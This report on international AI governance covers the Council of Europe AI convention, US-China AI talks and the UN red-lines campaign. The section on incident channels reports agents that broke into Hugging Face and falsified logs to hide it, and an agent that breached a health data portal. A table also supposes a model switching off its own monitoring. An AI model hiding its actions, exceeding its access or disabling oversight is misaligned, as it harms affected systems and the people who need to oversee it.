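American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, including work by government contractors. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mainly to federal agencies. The president can set terms for companies that work for the government, but has much less power over other companies.

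Both the opt-in and the opt-out let a government exclude companies from the human rights treaty, but with an opt-out it would have had to exempt them publicly. The opt-in spared Washington this embarrassment, and Hoxtell reports that American negotiators presented it as the only way they could sign.

Article 3 requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from private uses of AI and to declare how it will do so. A party can apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's explanatory report says these other measures need not include new laws and may be voluntary.

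Hoxtell slightly overstates this by calling it an exemption for most private activity. The duty to address the risks is binding, and critics at home can hold a government to its declaration. But if a government can meet the duty with a voluntary code, the duty may have little effect on its companies. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted the treaty's failure to cover public and private actors equally.

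The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only three declarations on companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose the looser option, "other appropriate measures". A party may change its declaration at any time, and according to the explanatory report, parties that choose the looser option are expected to do more as their own rules develop.

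### The exemption for national security

The two sides reversed roles on national security, with the United States asking for wider coverage and the EU insisting on an exemption. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility. They had fought to keep it out of the AI Act, and they did not authorize the Commission to include it in the treaty.

American officials argued that states that respect human rights should not make security exceptions for themselves, particularly in a text that might become a global standard. According to the NGO representative Hoxtell interviewed, they also reasoned that governments such as China's could not join a treaty that covered their security services. That may be right, but Hoxtell cites no other interviewee for it.

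The United States eventually gave way. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the "understanding" that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. NGOs helped to secure that last phrase. The exemption is narrow under the explanatory report. The convention still covers ordinary policing, and it covers systems with both security and civilian uses when they are used for civilian purposes. In practice, each government will be the first to judge what its security requires.

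The Europeans therefore made a concession on the rule on companies to get the United States to sign. The security exemption was a European demand, and the United States signed despite it.

### Two ratifications in two years

The United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, along with Britain, Israel, the EU and six smaller European states. The Council's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024).

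Donald Trump returned to the presidency four months later and rescinded the Biden order that had shaped the American position. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed the United States as a signatory but recorded no ratification and no declaration on companies. Hoxtell considered ratification under Trump highly unlikely.

European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU then ratified it on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows that Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October. The Council had recorded no further change by 26 November.

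| | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signatories | 21 (20 states and the EU) |
| Council of Europe members among them | 15 |
| Other states among them | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| Ratifications | 2 (the EU, Bosnia and Herzegovina) |
| Ratifications needed | 5, including 3 Council of Europe members |
| In force | No |

The EU's ratification counts as one, although it covers 27 countries, none of which has signed separately. It does not count towards the three member states required, because the EU does not belong to the Council. The treaty therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. The most likely candidates are the fourteen other members that have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain. Six of the eleven observer states that helped to negotiate the treaty have not signed it.

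This is slow compared with the landmine ban, which needed 40 ratifications and was in force fifteen months after governments signed it. But it is fairly normal for the Council of Europe, whose cybercrime convention also needed five ratifications and took from November 2001 to July 2004 to enter into force.

### A floor or a wasted concession

Supporters can present the convention as a base for later agreements. Its preamble says that further instruments may supplement it, and the Conference of the Parties may adopt protocols. Any state can apply to join. The cybercrime convention is their best precedent. As with the AI convention, the United States helped to negotiate it as an observer, and ratified it in 2006, five years after signing. States are still joining it. The Council of Europe recorded Papua New Guinea's accession in May 2026, and Kazakhstan joined in October.

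The comparison has a weak point, because countries gain much less by joining the AI convention. Parties to the cybercrime convention help each other obtain electronic evidence, so police and prosecutors have a practical reason to want their country to join. Hoxtell suggests that some countries may join the AI convention for a voice in its Conference of the Parties, whose rules the first members will write. But the Council's main practical aid, a method for assessing the risks of AI systems, is already available to countries that have not signed.

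Critics say that Europeans weakened the treaty to accommodate the United States, which still has not become a party. At the 1997 landmine conference, delegates refused the exceptions that the United States wanted, and it did not join. In the AI talks, negotiators accepted its main condition, and it signed the convention but has not joined it. One administration made the decision to sign, but the concession remains in the text for every country.

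Still, the concession did less damage than this suggests. Each party makes its own choice about companies, so American reluctance does not weaken what Norway or the EU has promised. Gilligan makes the same point about treaties that let members accept different limits. Britain, Canada and Japan also wanted the looser rule, so a stricter text might have lost them as well. All three signed, though none has ratified.

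Hoxtell's study finds that the exemptions will probably make the treaty less effective, but that its flexibility makes it easier to join and to adapt as AI changes. It also finds that the absence of China and the small role of poorer countries hurt the treaty's legitimacy, and that its value will depend on ratifications beyond Europe, on national laws and on how the Conference of the Parties works. Negotiators accepted a weaker treaty so that more countries would join, but a year after the study appeared, no country outside Europe has ratified it.

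For Europe, the more plausible reading is that the convention sets a minimum standard. Courts there could use it to interpret existing rights, and countries without an AI law would have a model to follow. It has not yet done anything to bind the states that lead in AI. China did not take part in the negotiations, and the EU's companies were already subject to stricter rules.

Future negotiators could protect themselves by tying such a concession to ratification. For instance, the convention might have offered the looser option on companies only to states that ratified within five years. The United States could still have signed without ratifying, but the looser option would then have expired.

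## Talks between the United States and China on AI

The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI since November 2023. The talks began without a campaign coalition, a UN mandate or any other state taking part, so they are the closest example in AI of the great-power route. In three years they have produced one sentence on nuclear weapons, a dialogue and a plan for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. None of these is legally binding, and none limits what either country may build.

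### From Woodside to Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times describes the meeting as the first high-level discussion of AI's dangers between the two countries and reports that Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. The foreign ministers agreed in April 2024 to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. The dialogue took place in Geneva on 14 May.

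Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the meeting went badly. The Americans wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control. The Chinese officials treated this as an academic worry and soon turned to American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. The two governments never held the dialogue again in that form.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the trouble in the talks on the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. If they are right, both sides can fix the problem by sending both senior officials and engineers. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described a problem that is harder to fix when he told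 the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

Sullivan's explanation that China suspected a trap probably accounts for its decision to send diplomats, which would have been a reasonable precaution. For the Chinese delegation, export controls were part of the same subject, because the United States was already limiting Chinese AI by restricting chips, without offering anything in return.

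### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Later accounts tend to overstate this. The Los Angeles Times describes a deal to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that the two presidents signed an agreement. But MacCarthy and Schonander explain that the statement was not a formal agreement, and that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. The diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce a policy that each side already favoured.

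The sentence also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could respect it and still let AI analyse signs of an incoming attack or recommend targets. A president with ten minutes to decide might then depend heavily on its analysis and recommendations. Neither country can check what software the other has put into its command system.

Sullivan still values the statement as "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. Six months earlier, Chinese officials had hardly wanted to discuss the subject.

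### The pause and the Mythos model

Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them uninterested. Werbach attributes the change to how each administration understood the competition. Biden's officials thought the United States could lead an AI race that might have no finish, and that it therefore made sense to manage common dangers along the way. Trump's officials thought the race could be won, and subtitled their 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Trump and Xi listed AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation when they met in Busan that year, according to World Journal, but the dialogue did not resume. Scientists from both countries kept meeting unofficially, for example in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Werbach mentions these meetings as a point of contact but does not credit them with any official result.

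On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

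Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said almost no US policymakers wanted formal talks with China on governing AI.

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Global Times, *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower purpose, a "protocol" on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Rivals can agree on this more easily because neither government has to restrict its own programmes to oppose criminals and terrorists. A month later, Bessent said that America's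 "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

### What the two governments wrote in September

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats. According to the news site Arab48, Bessent gave as examples cyberattacks by non-state groups and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that go out of control.

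The two governments then published separate texts. The American wording below comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording combines an English version from the State Council, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the eight-point list that the state news agency Xinhua published in Chinese.

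| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
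| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No mention |
| Military crisis communication | No mention | The two armed forces will sign a memorandum as soon as possible |

The texts require the same very limited actions of both governments but differ on what to call the technology. After the summit, a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing "respects" the American phrase, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, but Chinese officials continued to say "AI". The White House announced that Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "AI" in American government use.

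The meaning of "superintelligence" hardly matters for a dialogue, but it could matter a great deal for a treaty. Researchers use the term only for AI far beyond human ability. If Washington uses it for any AI at all, a clause limiting "super intelligence" could cover every chatbot or only a machine that nobody has built yet.

Neither text limits AI development, requires models to be tested or defines an incident. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him putting the American lead at one to two years, well above Epoch AI's average of seven months. He thinks a country that is ahead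 does not open up its technology to the other side.

Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, has said that countries should fit brakes before they set off. The Chinese government therefore sounds much more willing to accept limits, but the September text does not commit it to any.

On 28 September, a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing had moved towards the narrower American approach, which deals only with safety and warnings. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China would also keep talking to the United States. The bilateral talks do not oblige Beijing to choose between the two.

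### What an incident channel needs

The Axios article *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compare the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That hotline connected two governments that controlled their own missiles. A private company, however, will usually learn of an AI incident before its government does, so a line between the capitals is only the last part of the system for reporting one.

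Recent incidents illustrate the channel's purpose. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide the break-in. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have taken the breach for an American attack.

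Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA what the two governments would have to arrange. In order, a warning would require the following:

1. **A duty to report.** Each country needs rules that make its main AI companies tell the government about serious incidents.
2. **A threshold.** The two governments have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on.
3. **Staff.** People with technical training have to receive a report, judge it and reach their counterparts. They could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators.
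4. **Protection of secrets.** Each side must be able to send a useful warning without exposing more than it can afford to.

The threshold is hard to set. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Three hypothetical incidents show how much the choice of threshold matters.

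| Incident | Reported if the test is serious harm? | Reported if the test is unauthorised access abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's agent accidentally shuts down a hospital in Shanghai | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese company's agent copies files from an American university and damages nothing | No | Yes |
| A model being tested in an American laboratory switches off its own monitoring before engineers stop it | No | No |

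People who fear that humans will lose control of AI would most want to hear about laboratory incidents, because these give the earliest warning. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, counts unexpected behaviour during research as one kind of incident, alongside deliberate attacks. But companies and their governments have the strongest reasons to keep such events secret, since a full report would reveal what their best models can do.

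The need for secrecy makes it hard to share warnings even when both governments want to. If an agent has escaped through a flaw in widely used software, a warning that describes the flaw also tells the other government how to exploit it. Waiting until engineers have fixed the flaw avoids this but delays the warning. This is a small version of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

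The receiving government also has to believe the message. A state that launched a cyberattack on purpose could use the channel to call it an accident. Even so, a quick message that a company has lost control of an AI agent and is shutting it down could give the other side a reason to wait before retaliating. Sisson argues that both leaders should learn quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

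On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

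### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen, on the same day as their three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. In his published remarks, Xi said more generally that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

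The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions Bessent gave of the understanding. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

The first rule would seem to forbid the automatic guns that already protect ships from missiles. The second would allow them, and also drones that pick their own targets, as long as a person had ordered the operation. The Americans much more likely meant the second, since they were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same week.

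Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions humans must make, because otherwise commanders under pressure may simply approve what a machine recommends. China's armed forces want AI because it speeds up decisions, he said, and a person with a few seconds to approve a strike is only formally involved.

Trump went further than Bessent. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules, according to UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*. The Chinese embassy in Washington confirmed only that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may object to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal with Xi.

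The separate AI dialogue was due to follow. On 21 November the Taiwanese news site UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing for it through their trade talks. It is unclear whether that round took place or what it produced.

### What binds anyone

No result of these talks creates an obligation under international law.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
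| Woodside, November 2023 | Support for official talks | Discussion between the leaders |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement by both leaders |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A decision to start a dialogue | Separate statements by officials |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Separate texts from each government |
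| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account |

The September texts come closest to an agreement, because both governments put matching promises in writing. But nothing in them suggests that either government meant to take on legal duties, and neither text has a signature, a procedure for settling disputes or a rule on withdrawal. If China learned of a dangerous incident and kept silent, the United States could accuse it of breaking a promise but not of violating a treaty.

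The Shenzhen understanding is weaker still, because it is unwritten and the Vienna Convention's rules apply only to written agreements. International law can recognise a spoken promise, but there is no sign that either president intended to make a binding one. The planned memorandum between the two armed forces would at least be a signed document, although governments often use memoranda to avoid making a treaty.

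### Whether talking builds trust

MacCarthy and Schonander make the most careful case for modest talks. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and errors that damage critical infrastructure. Each government would then act for its own reasons, rather than give something up because the other does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel". It gives either side little room to trap the other and doesn't require verification.

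Sharing test methods can't produce restraint that a government would accept only if its rival accepted it too. Li Yan, who heads an institute at a Chinese state think tank, describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side will slow down alone. Suppose each government assigns a value of 4 to racing while the other slows down, 3 to slowing down together, 2 to racing together, and 1 to slowing down alone. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Sharing test methods doesn't change these payoffs.

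Talks could still help if they changed what the two governments believe. Suppose experts persuaded both that the leader in an unrestrained race could lose control of its own systems, so that racing alone was worth only 2.5. Each would then prefer to slow down if it expected the other to do the same. Trust would start to matter, because the remaining obstacle would be doubt that the other side would slow down. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit", and the best reason to start with one is that it could change these beliefs.

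So far Trump does not seem persuaded. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that it needed watching. Chinese views have apparently moved further. Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI in 2024, but two years later their government agreed to an incident channel, and Li now proposes that the two countries draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. Mythos and the incidents that followed probably caused more of this shift than the talks did, since the talks restarted only after a two-year gap.

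Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has argued for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities. But he thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. At a panel VOA covered, he said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each country therefore expects to come out ahead, so neither wants an agreement that would preserve the current gap.

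Each side also suspects the other of using safety concerns to gain an advantage. When Amodei and other American executives called for tighter rules in September, Trump dismissed talk of existential danger as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering designed to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

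The Los Angeles Times suggests that Beijing may plead weakness to win concessions, and notes that Washington now believes the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization put American companies at a disadvantage. So far there is little evidence of this happening on AI. The September texts contain no American concession on AI, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

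Other analysts think Beijing gains just by prolonging the talks. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Delay helps China if it is catching up, but the United States is using the same months to build stronger models and close gaps in its chip rules, so it is hard to say which side benefits more.

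The talks also depend heavily on the two presidents. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge. Trump has about two years left in office. His administration let Biden's dialogue lapse, and the next president could let this one lapse too without breaking any law.

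## The campaign for AI red lines at the United Nations

In September 2025 a coalition of NGOs and scientists tried to start a general AI treaty. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", which are bans on certain AI behaviors and uses. By early December 2026 governments had discussed AI at several summits but had not begun to negotiate such a treaty.

### What the campaign asked for

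Scientists had raised the idea of AI red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among them, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Eighteen months later, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley launched a public campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

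Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the UN on 22 September 2025. More than 200 people and 70 organisations backed it at the launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories include former presidents of Ireland and Colombia and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese developer Z.ai also signed. It is unusual for people inside an industry to support a treaty that would limit it, though these signatories cannot commit their employers.

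The campaign gives two kinds of examples. Limits on how people use AI would forbid them to:

- let it launch nuclear weapons or make critical command decisions about them
- let it kill without meaningful human control
- use it for mass surveillance or social scoring
- pass it off as a human being
- use it to make sexual images of children or to manipulate minors
- use superhuman persuasion to manipulate whole populations

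Limits on what AI systems themselves can do would rule out the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. They would also rule out systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that nobody can shut down immediately if humans lose control.

The campaign endorses none of these examples and wants scientists and diplomats to choose and define the lines. It also overstates how settled some of the examples are. It says the United States and China have accepted the nuclear rule, but their 2024 statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted the rule on surveillance, but in a non-binding recommendation.

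The treaty would contain a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee the parties. Governments would license and audit AI companies under national law, and an international inspectorate modelled on the IAEA could check their work.

### A year of summits

The organisers suggested several steps, each of which would prepare the next.

| Step the campaign suggested | What happened |
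|---|---|
| February 2026: governments endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India | Two weeks later there were still no universally agreed red lines |
| The UN's scientific panel describes which red lines are clear and verifiable | In September it published a brief on AI safety and loss of human control |
| July 2026: a UN meeting in Geneva defines red lines in an outcome document | The co-chairs published a summary of the discussion |
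| End of 2026: a General Assembly resolution invites negotiations, or a group of ministers opens them | No sign of either by early December |

The India summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. In Seoul, leading AI companies had promised to define the level of risk they would treat as intolerable. The campaign hoped that governments meeting in India would turn these promises into shared limits. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), by Global Partners Digital, an NGO that took part, describes a programme so broad and fragmented that it was hard to build a coalition around anything. The NGO also thought the hosts were too close to the technology companies whose investment they wanted. Red lines came up in conversations on the sidelines.

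A week after the summit, the US government cut ties with Anthropic because the company would not remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The campaign lists both as examples of red lines. The country with the most advanced AI was penalising a company for observing them voluntarily, which suggests it would oppose a treaty that made them compulsory.

An AI summit could still start a treaty. These summits produce only political commitments, but so did the 1996 Ottawa conference until Canada's foreign minister invited everyone back to sign a landmine ban. Switzerland will host the next AI summit and could do the same. However, a host usually wants every important government and company to attend, and an announcement like Canada's would drive some of them away.

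### The UN's panel and dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of two AI bodies the General Assembly created in 2025, has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year term. Its co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, both signed the red lines call. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, from July 2026. Like Epoch AI, the panel found that computing power is concentrated in the United States. It also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind.

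The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. Their caution is sensible, but the panel could still do what the campaign asked. Whether an outside tester could detect that a model had crossed a given line is a scientific question, and negotiators would need the answer whatever they decided to ban.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together with companies, scientists and NGOs. Its mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can negotiate binding rules. Under its present mandate, the Dialogue will meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

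The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The recurring themes it lists include narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, building capacity, and protecting human rights and children, but not red lines. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI.

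In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a problem for campaigners, who want prohibitions, because many of the governments whose votes they need mainly want computing power and trained people. The NPT's negotiators faced a similar problem and offered civilian nuclear technology in exchange for accepting the treaty's limits. The red lines campaign has not yet proposed an equivalent.

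The campaign may also have trouble reaching those governments through local NGOs. In a survey for CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, only 17 per cent of respondents said their organisations try to influence how companies and governments develop, use or regulate AI. Groups in poorer countries cited travel costs, strict visa rules and meetings held mostly in English as obstacles. The landmine campaign, by contrast, could rely on aid workers who were already treating the injured in affected countries.

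### What Guterres asked for instead

At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had just called for international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) adds that he wanted independent verification. Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

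On 23 November, at a summit he hosted in Barbados with its prime minister, Mia Mottley, Guterres asked governments to develop a softer instrument, an "AI Risk Management Framework", within a year. He wants independent experts to test powerful models and governments to tell each other about serious incidents. The framework would help countries build national systems. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that it is neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

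The framework might help prepare for a treaty, since inspectors would need common tests and incident reports in any case. It could also replace a treaty, because a government that dislikes red lines can now say it is working on the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the framework's future depends heavily on whether his successor takes it up. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised to support it.

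### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

While the UN was holding discussions, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) by treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

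By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China became the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia has since accepted it, according to the Russian news site Klerk. The organisation is not yet fully operational, but Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first meeting of members in Beijing.

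WAICO's stated aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, to help developing countries build capacity, and to shape rules and technical standards. No reported term of the agreement limits what a member may build. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called it more an exercise in optics than a set of clear commitments. The Business Times' *Waico* argues instead that the organisation could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority, which seems plausible if members adopt Chinese models and standards together. China has also promised 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which answers the request that governments ranked first before Geneva.

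No earlier case began quite as WAICO did. China chose the members and the subject, as Washington and Moscow did with the NPT, but it left out the United States, its main rival, and recruited states with little AI technology. It has since tried to widen the membership. In October it invited the European Commission to join, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States in November. No G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories. As long as those countries stay out, WAICO gives China a group of friendly votes but little ability to limit anyone else's AI.

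### How the campaign compares with earlier ones

Campaigners who secured the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons had four advantages that the red lines campaign mostly lacks.

| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | AI red lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined object | Yes | Yes | In dispute | No, only examples |
| Identifiable victims | Many, still increasing | Survivors of bombings and tests | Hard to prove | For some lines, such as those on children |
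| Core group | Canada, Austria and others | Six states | Seven states, none offering to host separate talks | None so far |
| Forum that can vote | Yes | Yes | No | None yet, though the General Assembly could create one |

The most serious of these gaps is that the call does not define what would be banned. Leaving the list open made it easier to collect signatures, since people who fear surveillance and people who fear runaway machines could support the same text. Defining a line is much harder. One possible line is a ban on AI that significantly improves itself without explicit human authorisation. Suppose a manager approves a project in January and AI agents then spend six months designing the next model. If the January approval counts as authorisation, the ban would stop almost nothing, but if a person must approve every change, it would halt much automated research. A strict ban on systems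 that nobody can immediately shut down might cover every model that the public can download, because the developer cannot switch off the copies. Z.ai, which signed the call, has released models of this kind.

The campaign has made some progress in choosing subjects. It held six workshops in five countries in its first six months, and reports that the same six subjects came up at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

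Only some of these subjects have victims a campaign could point to. The launch release mentioned suicides linked to AI, and the UN panel has documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental illness. In June, the G7 leaders agreed on measures to protect children. Loss of control, which worries many of the scientists most, has no comparable group of victims, and a treaty would aim to prevent there ever being one. Campaigners could therefore win a treaty on children that does not address the gravest dangers.

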